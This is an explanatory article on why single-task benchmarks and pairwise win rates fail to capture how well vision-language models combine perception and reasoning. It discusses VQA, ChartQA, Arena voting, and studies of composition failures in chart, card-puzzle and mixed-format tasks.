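# Why separate-task benchmarks and pairwise win rates fail to measure joint abilities in vision-language models

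## Two ways of scoring a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user might upload a photo of a car's dashboard and ask what the warning lights mean. Answers can be a word, a number or several paragraphs. Most current models cut the image into small patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and pass those numbers to a language model along with the question.

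Developers and researchers compare vision-language models mainly in two ways. They give every model the same questions and count the right answers, or they judge which of two models' answers to the same question is better.

### A fixed test, from question to score

A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A static benchmark uses the same questions and reference answers for every model. In a single-task benchmark, most questions test the same skill, such as counting or reading text in images.

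*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), short for visual question answering, did much to set the pattern for questions about images. The researchers paid online workers to write some 760,000 questions about roughly 250,000 images. They asked for questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any human looking at the picture could answer easily. A typical recognition question was "What kind of cheese is on the pizza?" Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase.

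A script scores the answers automatically. It puts the model's answer into lower case, turns number words into digits, removes punctuation and articles, and counts how many of the ten people gave exactly that answer. If n people did, the model earns min(n/3, 1) points. For example, if two of the ten wrote "mozzarella", a model that answers "mozzarella" gets two thirds of a point. If three or more had written it, the model would get the full point. The model's accuracy is its average score over all questions.

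This works because the answers are short. In the VQA data, 89% of them are a single word. Once wording can vary, exact matching penalizes trivial differences. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a model that loses the point for answering "dog" when the stored answer is "dogs". Having ten human answers per question reduces the problem, since a few people may have written the singular, but collecting them takes time and money.

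*Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextVQA, a benchmark for reading text in images, because the leading models of the time could not read. Up to 21% of the questions that visually impaired people ask about photos of their surroundings involve text, such as the temperature on an oven, but these questions were rare in the standard datasets. TextVQA has 45,336 questions on 28,408 images. One question asks for the brand of the crayons in an image, and the reference answer is "crayola".

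*ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) tests models on questions about charts. One question asks for the peak value of the orange line in a line chart, and the stored answer is 87. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the stored answer, so any whole number from 83 to 91 would count, but an answer in words must match the stored answer exactly.

"Single-task" is a rough label, especially for ChartQA, where one question can test more than one thing. Masry and colleagues sorted 300 of their human-written questions by type and found that about 76% combined several operations, such as finding two values and subtracting one from the other. But all the benchmark's questions are about charts, and the result is a single accuracy figure.

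### A comparison, from prompt to win rate

A pairwise comparison doesn't require a stored answer. A visitor to Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site reveals the models' names only after the visitor votes for the better answer. Hiding the names stops people from voting based on a model's reputation. Arena uses the votes for its leaderboards and draws two new models for the next prompt after each vote, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. *Chatbot Arena* introduced this design for text-only models. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for images, in which the software picks two vision-language models whenever the user's first message contains a picture.

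A model's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons in which the voter prefers its answer. On WildVision, another voting site for image chats, OpenAI's GPT-4o won 77% of its comparisons with its predecessor, GPT-4V (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, *WildVision*, 2024).

Voters on that site could also call a tie or mark both answers as bad. Of 8,076 votes, 5,771 named a winner, 979 were ties and 1,326, or about one in six, were for "both bad". A winning answer was preferred to the other one, but it may still be wrong.

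Chou and colleagues had doctoral students judge 100 of the same contests. Excluding ties, the site's users agreed with these experts 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. This is decent evidence that ordinary voters choose much as careful ones do, though even careful voters disagree on nearly a quarter of the contests that have a winner.

Human votes arrive slowly, and a developer who wants a result today can put a judge model in the voter's place. A judge model is a model that someone asks to grade an answer or to choose the better of two. Lu and colleagues picked 500 prompts from their users' chats and had every model answer all of them. GPT-4o, as judge, compared each answer with the one from a fixed rival, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and returned one of five verdicts. GPT-4o's own answers did as follows:

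| Verdict against Claude 3 Sonnet | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Much better | 255 |
| Better | 148 |
| Tie | 14 |
| Worse | 72 |
| Much worse | 11 |

The win rate is (255 + 148) / 500, or 80.6%. This counts ties as non-wins; splitting them evenly between the two models would give 82%. The choice of opponent affects the win rate far more than the treatment of ties. The 80.6% and the earlier 77% cannot be compared directly because one is against Claude 3 Sonnet and the other is against GPT-4V. Leaderboards therefore use a formula to turn many such results into one strength score per model.

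GPT-4o also graded its own answers in that table, which is a reason to treat its margin with some care. Across all the models, though, the judge's ranking was close to the ranking from human votes, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order).

### Joint ability, and two cartons of milk

Joint ability is the ability to use two or more skills, or image and text evidence, together to answer one question. *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a shopping trip, and a good test question can be adapted from part of that example. Someone photographs a dairy shelf and asks a model which of two cartons of milk is the cheaper buy. One carton holds a litre and is labelled $4 with 20% off. The other holds 1.5 litres and costs $7 with 25% off.

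To answer properly, the model has to:

- recognise the two milk cartons among whatever else is on the shelf;
- read the sizes, prices and discounts;
- work out from their positions which label belongs to which carton;
- know that "20% off" takes a fifth off the price, and that cartons of different sizes call for a price per litre;
- do the arithmetic;
- put the result into a sentence the shopper can use.

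These correspond to the six skills that Yu and colleagues distinguish: recognition, text reading, spatial awareness, knowledge, maths and language generation. The sum is short.

| Carton | Price after discount | Price per litre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | $4 × 0.80 = $3.20 | $3.20 |
| 1.5 litres | $7 × 0.75 = $5.25 | $5.25 ÷ 1.5 = $3.50 |

The one-litre carton is cheaper on both counts.

Only some mistakes change that answer. A model that pairs each price label with the wrong carton would get $5.25 a litre for the small carton and about $2.13 for the large one, and would recommend the large one. A model that reads everything correctly but ignores the discounts would compare $4 a litre with about $4.67 and still pick the small carton. Random guessing would also pick it half the time. The answer "the one-litre carton" is therefore weak evidence that a model did all the steps, and a tester would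 learn more by also asking for the two prices per litre.

Failures of this kind occur in real use. One WildVision user uploaded a sudoku grid and asked for its first row as text, with a zero for each empty cell. GPT-4V, now an old model, gave the five printed digits correctly and in order but put all the zeros at the end. It had read the digits without keeping track of their positions, so its answer was wrong.

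### How the field came to use both

Researchers tested models on labelling pictures before they tested them on answering questions about pictures. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, trace this history to ImageNet, a collection that grew to more than 14 million labelled images, and to a yearly contest held on part of it from 2010. Programs had to name the main object in each picture. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet missed the right label in its five best guesses only 15.3% of the time, a much lower error rate than the runner-up's, and neural networks became the field's dominant method.

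In 2015, VQA shifted testing from labeling images to answering questions about them, and datasets such as TextVQA and ChartQA followed, targeting particular weaknesses. A single model could soon attempt all of these tasks, so researchers wrote broader tests. MMBench covers many kinds of perception and reasoning with multiple-choice questions, and MMMU draws on college-level subjects. But Yu and colleagues found that the standard tests typically required only one or two skills at a time, so they wrote MM-Vet to test more skills together.

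Voting on image chats spread in 2024. That June, the research group LMSYS added images to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and collected 17,429 votes on nine models in about two weeks (LMSYS, *The Multimodal Arena is Here!*, 2024). By 13 March 2026, the site's vision leaderboard ranked 102 models using 694,202 votes (Arena, 2026). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models added to the leaderboard through October.

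Developers kept using fixed tests alongside voting for practical reasons. Once a test exists, a developer can run it on a new model in an afternoon, run it again next month on the same questions, and compare the two scores directly. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj also note that scores often become less reliable as evaluators move from fixed accuracy towards human or automatic judgement.

Fixed tests become less useful as models improve. By 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% on ChartQA, which left little room to tell strong models apart. In response, *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,948 new questions on charts from 157 sources, and the same model scored 55.81%. The new set includes dashboards, follow-up questions and questions with no answer in the chart, so the drop can't be attributed to any single missing skill. But it shows that the 90% score depended heavily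 on which chart questions the testers had chosen. When scores get too high, researchers replace the test with a harder one, which is much easier than recruiting voters.

A fixed test is poorly suited to requests without one right answer. Chou and colleagues object that existing benchmarks consist mostly of single questions with predetermined answers, while real users hold conversations and change their minds about what they want. On the voting sites, people ask for captions, stories, and explanations of memes. No list of stored answers could cover every good reply to "Explain this image", but a person can compare two replies in a minute.

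Neither method directly measures what the shopper with the milk needs. If a model scores high on separate tests of recognition, text reading and arithmetic, we still don't know whether it can use all three on one photo of a shelf. If another model wins four comparisons out of five, we don't know from that win rate whether its answers were correct, or whether it used the price labels at all.

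## What separate skill scores leave unknown

Suppose a model reads the labels correctly on 80 of 100 shelf photos and does the price arithmetic correctly on 70 of the same 100. It could do both correctly on anywhere from 50 to 70 photos. The model misreads 20 photos and miscalculates on 30. If no photo has both errors, the model does both tasks correctly on 50 photos. If all 20 misread photos are among the 30 with wrong arithmetic, it does both correctly on 70.

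If a model has accuracy p on one skill and q on another, measured on the same questions, the share of questions where it succeeds at both is between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). If the two kinds of error are independent, the share is p × q, or 56% for accuracies of 80% and 70%. But the errors may well be related, because a cluttered shelf is harder to read and also has more prices to compare. That would push the share towards 70%.

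We learn even less from separate benchmarks, because these limits hold only when both skills are tested on the same questions. A developer who takes a reading score from TextVQA and an arithmetic score from ChartQA has no question that measured both skills, and so can't work out the overlap from the results. Multiplying the two scores assumes that the errors are independent and that each skill works as well on a photo of milk cartons as on the original test images.

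The range gets wider as a question requires more skills. The milk question requires six. A model with 90% accuracy on each could get all six right on as few as 40% of such questions (100% minus six times 10%) or as many as 90%. If its errors on each skill were independent, it would get all six right on 53%.

### How small errors compound

The same arithmetic applies when a question requires one skill many times. If a model reads each fact with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it has about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of reading 40 facts without a mistake. Forty facts is a realistic number. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) show models eight cards with five relevant facts on each.

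Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same calculation to find how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, then all t steps succeed with probability p^t, which falls to one half after about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, or 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. On a benchmark of single steps, the second model would lead by only 0.9 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as noise near the maximum score.

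The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that a model never corrects a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues had text models keep a running sum over many turns, accuracy per turn fell, partly because models made more mistakes when the context contained their earlier ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned in writing before each answer.

The assumption that errors are independent can also be accurate for one model and inaccurate for another. Dai and colleagues asked models to read every card in 400 grids of eight cards. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 98.78% of the cards correctly. Independent errors would leave about 363 perfect grids, and it had 362. LLaVA-OneVision-7B read 79.59% of the cards correctly, which would give about 64 perfect grids. It had only 8, because its errors were spread so evenly that almost every grid contained at least one.

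### Testing the parts and the whole on the same question

This arithmetic concerns whether the parts succeed together, but a model can get every part right and still get the whole question wrong. Press and colleagues documented this in the text model GPT-3 in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples on which a model gets each of two steps right but their combination wrong, and finds it in newer text models too. One of its tasks is to add 100 to a number and double the result.

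With images, a tester also has to check that the model can get the necessary facts out of the picture. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, do this by giving the same model three tests on each question:

- **Extract.** The model gets the image and the full question, and reports only the facts needed to answer it.
- **Solve.** The model gets the question and the correct facts as text, without the image, and answers.
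- **Direct.** The model gets the image and the question, and answers without writing any intermediate values.

A composition failure is a question on which the model passes Extract and Solve but fails Direct. In the milk carton example, the model would correctly list the sizes, prices and discounts from the photo and pick the cheaper carton from a typed list, but pick the wrong one when given only the photo and the question. Solve always supplies the correct facts, so a misreading in Extract can't affect the Solve result.

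The method needs questions whose underlying facts are known exactly. For charts, Wang and colleagues used the images and data tables from ChartQA but not its original questions. A program checked each table against the chart's annotations, picked two values by a fixed rule, and wrote three questions asking which value is larger, what their difference is, and what their sum is. The 359 test charts gave 1,077 questions.

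CLEVR, the second source, is a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects such as cubes and cylinders. Each of its counting questions comes with a small program that computes the answer. The researchers paired counting questions about the same scene and asked for the same three operations. One item asks how many things there are, how many others share the tiny cube's material, and what the difference is. The counts are 7 and 3, so the answer is 4. There are 33,723 such test questions.

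An Extract answer counts as correct only if both numbers are right and in the order the question mentions them. Numerical answers must match exactly, without the 5% margin that ChartQA normally allows.

Two measures summarise the results. The *composition failure share* is the fraction of a model's Direct errors that are composition failures. The *composition failure rate* is how often a model fails Direct on questions where it passes both Extract and Solve. The lower this rate, the more reliably passing Extract and Solve predicts passing Direct.

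### What the three tests found

Wang and colleagues tested four open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Molmo2-O-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and MiniCPM-V 4.5. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Failure share | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Qwen | 81.1 | 86.8 | 63.5 | 40.2 | 20.5 |
| ChartQA | Molmo | 75.5 | 94.3 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 38.2 |
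| ChartQA | InternVL | 90.3 | 97.6 | 66.6 | 75.6 | 28.7 |
| ChartQA | MiniCPM | 77.2 | 98.1 | 61.6 | 56.5 | 28.8 |
| CLEVR | Qwen | 56.3 | 94.5 | 37.5 | 46.1 | 54.2 |
| CLEVR | Molmo | 20.9 | 99.0 | 32.4 | 17.7 | 57.7 |

Composition failures make up between 17.7% and 75.6% of Direct errors. Three quarters of InternVL's wrong answers about charts were on questions whose parts it could do.

In the first row, Qwen scores 81.1% on Extract and 86.8% on Solve. From these scores alone, we can tell only that it passes both on between 67.9% and 81.1% of the questions. The two failure measures narrow that range. Qwen gets 36.5% of the questions wrong in Direct, and 40.2% of those errors are composition failures, which is 14.7% of all questions. These composition failures also make up 20.5% of the questions where Qwen passes both parts, so it must pass both on about 71.6% of all questions. The exact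 count is 770 of 1,077, or 71.5%.

Yet Direct accuracy is only 63.5%, below the lowest possible value for passing both parts. The three averages are therefore enough to show that at least 4.4% of the questions were composition failures, but not that the true figure was more than three times as high.

Direct accuracy also includes correct answers to questions on which the model failed a part, so subtracting the composition failures from the 71.5% understates it. Qwen answered 612 of the 770 questions correctly, plus another 72 on which it had failed at least one part. A model can misread both bars in a chart and still correctly say which is taller.

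Molmo's results on the same charts show that even the exact overlap is a poor guide to performance on Direct. Molmo passed both parts on 774 questions, almost the same number as Qwen, so a tester who knew only those counts would have rated the two models about equal. But Molmo failed Direct on 296 of those questions, compared with 158 for Qwen.

Composition failures can also make up a small share of a model's errors while occurring at a high rate. On CLEVR, they are a small part of Molmo's errors because it passed both parts on only about a fifth of the questions, but it failed Direct on more than half of those.

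### Writing the facts down first

If a model can read the facts and can solve the problem from them, an obvious remedy is to separate the two steps. Wang and colleagues first tried this without any training. The model extracted the facts in one call, then answered in a second call that included those facts as text but not the image. Accuracy on the chart questions rose for all four models, by 11.6 to 24.1 points.

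They then trained the models to do both in one response, a method they call State Realization Tuning. The "state" is the list of facts needed to answer the question. Each training example has an image, a question, and a target response that gives the facts and then the answer. Training adjusts only a small set of weights added to the language part of the model. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with only the final answer as the target.

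| Model, on ChartQA charts | Direct, untrained | Two calls, untrained | Trained on answers only | Trained on facts, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 63.5 | 75.1 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| Molmo | 58.0 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 91.5 |
| InternVL | 66.6 | 90.7 | 87.7 | 94.0 |
| MiniCPM | 61.6 | 82.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |

Some of the gain from the last method comes from better reading. After training, Qwen wrote both chart values correctly 89.1% of the time, up from 81.1% in the original Extract test. The share of pre-training composition failures that the model now answers correctly is a cleaner measure of the repair. On the charts, writing the facts first repaired 92.5% to 98.1% of these failures, while training on answers alone repaired 58.3% to 82.4%. The models also still answered correctly at least 97% of the questions they had originally got right.

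Two control experiments help explain why writing the facts before the answer works. In one, the models wrote a meaningless placeholder before the answer, and accuracy stayed close to that of answer-only training, so a longer response was not enough. In the other, they learned to write the same facts after the answer, and again did clearly worse than with the facts first. A language model produces its response piece by piece, and each piece can depend on the ones already written. The model can therefore use the facts in its answer, much as it uses the typed facts in Solve, only if it writes them first.

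Telling untrained models to identify the facts but not write them did not help. All four models scored below their Direct results under the standard scoring. InternVL fell to 11.6%, mostly because 79% of its responses broke the required format. With more lenient scoring, MiniCPM scored about a point above Direct.

These results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in reading and calculating before the model starts its answer. *From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four newer small models, which averaged 87% to 91% on separate visual judgements but 58.6% on a two-choice question that combined them. Their scores on the combined question rose when they could reason in writing.

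The limit isn't fixed, though. On CLEVR, Qwen reached 93.7% with answer-only training and 95.4% when it wrote the facts first, so it learned to answer almost as well without writing them down. The CLEVR training set was about sixteen times as large as the chart training set, which may be why the two scores were so close.

*ChartProbe* (2026) describes training models on one simple chart skill at a time, such as reading values or finding a difference, with no complex questions. The models still improved on complex questions, including some from ChartQA and CLEVR. Some apparent failures to combine skills may therefore come from individual skills that are only just good enough. A model might read two bars correctly when that is its only task, but misread them when it also has to subtract. Wang and colleagues can't rule this out, because Extract and Direct are separate runs, and passing the first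 doesn't show that the model read the same values during the second.

When a model writes down what it reads from a chart, its mistakes can carry into the answer. After training, the models' answers followed from the chart values they had written more than 99% of the time, whether or not those values were right. Free-form reasoning can also introduce errors. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) reports cases where a model wrote a false spatial relation while its internal state still held the true one, and a correct answer became a wrong one. In *See, Think, Use* (2026), step-by-step reasoning helped with some maths problems but made Qwen less accurate on one set of questions where its perception had already failed.

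### How far the result carries

The failures persisted when Wang and colleagues reworded all three tests in two other ways. Molmo's failure rate on charts stayed between 30% and 35%, and MiniCPM's between 27% and 29%. The presence of an image also doesn't explain why Direct is harder than Solve. Adding the image to Solve lowered Qwen's accuracy only from 86.8% to 85.4%, and Molmo's from 94.3% to 92.1%.

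Exact scoring may inflate the failure rates somewhat, since a sum that is off by 1% counts as wrong. But it can't explain the failures on questions that only require picking the larger value. On these questions, Qwen failed Direct 26.4% of the time when it had passed both parts, a higher rate than on sums or differences.

A more serious limit is that the questions come from templates. People rarely ask for the sum of two arbitrary chart values, and for a task like explaining a meme, no one has a verified list of the facts needed. The researchers also tried four further kinds of question, including three-value arithmetic and comparing sets of colours. Qwen's failure rate on these ranged from 45% to 96%, but the 96% is based on only the 26 questions, out of 291, where Qwen passed both parts. On one kind, ranking groups of objects by their counts, Molmo never passed both parts, so its failure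 rate can't be calculated.

The models are also small, and the Direct test does not allow the written reasoning that leading models now commonly use. The rates in the table are therefore not estimates for the best current systems.

Evidence on larger models is less direct. *MMGist* (2026) sorts the errors of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a broad visual benchmark and attributes 41.5% of them to faulty reasoning after correct perception. It doesn't test whether the model could have answered the same questions with the visual facts given as text, so it can't separate composition failures from failures of reasoning alone. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses text-only questions that require models to combine facts they already know without writing out the steps, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step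 questions correctly and 34% of the three-step ones. Strong models can evidently combine facts without writing them down, but much less reliably when a third step is added.

Molmo's CLEVR results raise a problem with the method itself. Molmo scored 32.4% on Direct and only 20.9% on Extract, so it often answered correctly without being able to report the two counts. Nearly three quarters of its correct Direct answers came on questions where it failed at least one of the other tests. Some of these answers were probably lucky, since "which is larger" has only three possible answers and two wrong counts can have the right difference. For others, the model may have estimated the quantities well enough to answer the question but not to report exact counts.

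A model can fail Extract and still answer the question correctly. Wang and colleagues nevertheless label every Direct error an extraction failure if the model also failed Extract. Some of those errors may have another cause, such as a failure to combine facts that the model had partly seen.

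## Tests of whether models can combine facts they can read

The chart questions above need only two facts each, but many everyday choices depend on more. Someone packing a bag, for example, has to stay within a budget and a weight limit and leave out things that don't go together. Dai and colleagues built a test around such choices, using invented items so that a program could check every answer.

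### Choosing three cards out of eight

Each image shows a grid of cards, one per item. Each card gives the item's cost, weight, value, colour and type, and lists compatible items. The model has to pick a set of items that meets several conditions at once. In one four-card puzzle, the model must pick exactly three items with a total cost of at most 26 and a total weight of at most 16. At least one must be yellow, at most one can be type alpha, and all three must be compatible with each other.

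A program generated the puzzles, tried every possible selection of cards and kept only those puzzles with exactly one valid answer. There are 400 puzzles of each size (two, four, six and eight cards). The two-card puzzles are trivial, since the model has to pick both cards. In the others it picks three.

Dai and colleagues score reading and choosing separately. To test reading, they show the model one card at a time and ask for everything on it. The model passes a puzzle only if it gets every field on every card right. To test choosing, they show the whole grid and check whether the selected items meet all the conditions.

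Seven of the eight open models tested read all 8,000 separate cards correctly, and the eighth, InternVL3-8B, misread one. But on the eight-card puzzles, every model chose a valid set from the image less than a fifth of the time. The last column below shows results for a version that lists the same facts as text.

| Model | Valid choices from image (%) | Valid choices from text (%) |
|---|---|---|
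| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.75 | 15.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.25 | 19.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 18.50 | 28.25 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.25 | 16.50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.50 | 9.75 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 19.75 | 33.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.00 | 32.50 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4.75 | 15.25 |

A card on its own is easier to read than one in a crowded grid, so the researchers also asked the reading questions with the whole grid in view. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 362 of the 400 eight-card grids perfectly, but it chose a valid set in only 21 of those 362 (5.80%). Its rate on all 400 grids was almost the same, so misread cards explain almost none of its failures. InternVL3-8B read 389 grids perfectly and chose a valid set in 13.37% of them. The check is useless for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which read only eight grids perfectly.

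As with Extract and Direct, reading and choosing are separate runs, so a model may still misread a card while choosing.

### How much of the gap is plain difficulty

Finding the one valid set requires searching through possible sets as well as reading the cards. Even someone who had memorised all eight cards would still have to add up costs and weights and rule out incompatible pairs, and most people would want to do this on paper. A model could therefore fail at this task without having any special trouble combining facts.

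The number of possible selections also grows quickly with the number of cards, which makes the fall in accuracy hard to interpret:

| Cards | Possible selections | Random guess (%) | Gemma-3-27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 25 | 70.50 |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 33.75 |
| 8 | 56 | 1.8 | 19.75 |

Gemma's accuracy falls by 72% between four and eight cards, but a guesser's accuracy falls by 93%. The raw drop therefore can't show that the model gets worse at combining facts when there are more of them.

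Trouble finding the right cards is not the main cause of the models' low scores on the original puzzles. In one control, the prompt describes each of three cards by features unique to it, such as a cost of 13, and the model returns their names. With eight cards, four of the smaller models found all three 65.75% to 97.5% of the time, compared with 5.75% to 12.5% on the original puzzles. Because this control removes the whole calculation, it can't show whether the models struggle with combining facts or with adding and searching.

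Dai and colleagues then kept the task of choosing but applied only some of the conditions. Dropping conditions also makes more answers valid, so this test does not isolate the effect of combining conditions. The table shows how often a random choice would succeed with eight cards, based on the researchers' counts of valid answers.

| Conditions applied | Valid selections out of 56 | Random choice (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Gemma-3-4B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) |
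|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 36.31 | 64.8 | 95.25 | 91.00 | 95.75 |
| Cost and weight | 14.87 | 26.6 | 49.50 | 37.25 | 55.75 |
| Compatibility | 3.36 | 6.0 | 29.75 | 14.00 | 48.00 |
| All of them | 1 | 1.8 | 13.25 | 11.75 | 14.25 |

The models already struggle with the budgets alone and with compatibility alone. If combining the conditions added no further difficulty, the combined rate would roughly equal the product of the three separate rates. For Qwen the product is 14.0%, close to the actual 13.25%. Gemma-3-4B does better than its product of 4.7%, and only Gemma-3-12B does clearly worse, with 14.25% against 25.6%. The calculation is crude because the three kinds of condition all apply to one selection and aren't independent, but it gives little evidence that combining them consistently adds difficulty.

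The text version shows how much of the problem is visual. Gemma-3-27B loses 80 points with images and recovers only about 14 of them when the facts are typed. Gemma-3-12B does slightly worse with text than with images. Images make the puzzles harder for most of the models, but these models would fail most of the puzzles in text too.

Poor results on a second task are harder to explain by the task's difficulty. Each card describes a one-way link between two points and its cost, and the model has to find the cheapest route from A to H. The correct route always has three links, while the number of cards rises from 4 to 16. Four models read every individual card correctly, but their accuracy in finding the route fell from at least 94% with 4 cards to between 13.25% and 42.5% with 16.

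The task's design gave away the answer. The three correct cards were always numbered 01 to 03, and every other link cost more than the whole correct route, so a model could have succeeded by taking the three lowest-cost links. The task is therefore a poor measure of route-finding, but the models' failures are also hard to blame on a demanding search. Dai and colleagues report the same split between reading and route-finding in a stricter version without these giveaways. Text helped unevenly here too. With sixteen cards, it raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 40.5% to 71.25% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 39% to 27.75%.

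In the most informative experiment, the model wrote out every card as structured data, and an ordinary program searched that data for a valid selection. For comparison, the researchers also had the model make the selection from its own written list.

| Model, eight cards | Direct (%) | Model chooses from its list (%) | Program chooses from the list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.75 | 5.25 | 92.25 |
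| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.75 | 10.50 | 96.75 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.25 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.00 | 10.25 | 89.50 |

Gemma-3-4B is the exception because it usually left cards off its list. The other three models wrote down nearly everything the program needed but still could not use it themselves. Writing the facts first helped on the chart questions, where only one sum, subtraction or comparison then remained, whereas almost all the work on the eight-card questions remained after the cards were listed.

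The card puzzles give strong evidence that a near-perfect reading score is a poor predictor of how well a model makes decisions based on what it reads. They give weaker evidence of a separate fault in combining facts, because a model that is only bad at adding and searching would produce much the same results.

### Skills learned apart and tested together

In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called ComPABench to test whether a model trained on two skills separately can then use both on one problem.

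One skill is finding the total area of several shapes from their printed dimensions. The other is finding which shape on a grid is closest to a given target. The combined question asks for the total area of the target and its nearest neighbour. Each kind of question has an image version and a version that describes the same sort of scene in words. The models trained on 4,000 examples of each skill and saw no combined questions before the test.

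The researchers compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts of its own, and training favours those that end in the right answer and follow the required format. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, separately on text and on images. These are the scores on combined questions:

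| Training on the separate skills | Text, 3B (%) | Text, 7B (%) | Images, 3B (%) | Images, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 46.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| Supervised | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement | 93.0 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |

Supervised training made the text models nearly perfect at each skill but almost eliminated their ability to combine the two. They may have learned two fixed procedures so thoroughly that they applied one or the other to every question. Reinforcement learning on text instead improved their ability to combine the skills, which shows that these models are well able to answer the combined question when the scene is described in words.

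With images, the same method left a large gap between performance on the separate tasks and on the combined one. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored 74.6% on areas and 83.2% on positions. If its errors on the two tasks were independent, it would answer about 62% of combined questions correctly, twice its actual 31.2%. Harder images may explain part of the shortfall, because the combined images have both the grid and the printed dimensions, while the area images have no grid.

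Li and colleagues narrowed the gap with two changes. They required the model to describe the image before reasoning about it, and they rewarded correct intermediate results, such as the area of one shape, as well as the final answer. Their tests of each change on the 7B model are a direct warning about single-skill scores:

| Reinforcement learning | Areas (%) | Positions (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
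| Standard | 74.6 | 83.2 | 31.2 |
| With image description | 87.4 | 84.6 | 28.0 |
| With intermediate rewards | 76.0 | 85.8 | 39.6 |
| With both | 73.8 | 88.4 | 52.8 |

The model with only the image description has the highest average on the two separate skills, 86%. A developer choosing by that average would pick it over the model with both changes, which averages 81%. But the model with only the image description is the worst of the four on combined questions, and the model with both changes is the best.

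The good text results don't extend to every task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that text-only models trained on single insertions or deletions in a data structure improved little or not at all on tasks that mixed the two operations. Training on mixed sequences clearly helped. Switching between skills can evidently require its own training, even without images.

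### The same facts in one format or three

A fairer test of combination would keep the reasoning and the number of facts the same and change only where the facts appear. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with small logic puzzles. A puzzle might state that Erin is friendly, purple and red, and give the rule that a person with all three qualities is clean. The model then picks which of four statements follows, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

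The rules are always in text. The three facts appear as sentences, simple diagrams or synthetic speech. In one condition all three facts share a format, and in another each fact has a different format. Four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 puzzles per condition.

| Model | All text (%) | All images (%) | All speech (%) | One fact in each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5d | 87.7 | 50.5 | 59.4 | 30.2 |
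| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.8 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 49.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 92.4 | 74.8 | 89.3 | 48.8 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 99.6 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 79.1 |

With mixed facts, three of the four models scored far below their score in their worst single format. If they only had trouble with images, their mixed scores should have fallen between those for their best and worst formats. Accuracy averaged 52.0% with mixed facts and 94.6% with text alone. The logic is equally hard in every format, so the objection that undermined much of the card evidence applies only weakly here.

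The results are consistent with models overlooking one of the three facts. The wrong options follow from rules for someone who has two of the qualities but not the third, such as a person who is purple and red but not friendly, so a model that misses one fact can arrive at a wrong option. Phi-4 lost less than a point relative to images alone, so this failure isn't inevitable in a small model. The mixed condition also includes speech, so the 52% doesn't measure how well models combine image and text alone.

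Wang, Hou and colleagues also tested three of the models on related puzzles in which only one fact mattered and the others were distractions. The models were nearly perfect at saying which of four facts appeared in the input, though this is easier than noticing every fact without being told what to look for. The researchers then split the puzzle into two prompts, first asking the model to list all the facts and then giving it the rules and the question. Accuracy rose substantially for all three models. The researchers had already told the models to think step by step in the original single prompt, so the improvement came from listing the facts first.

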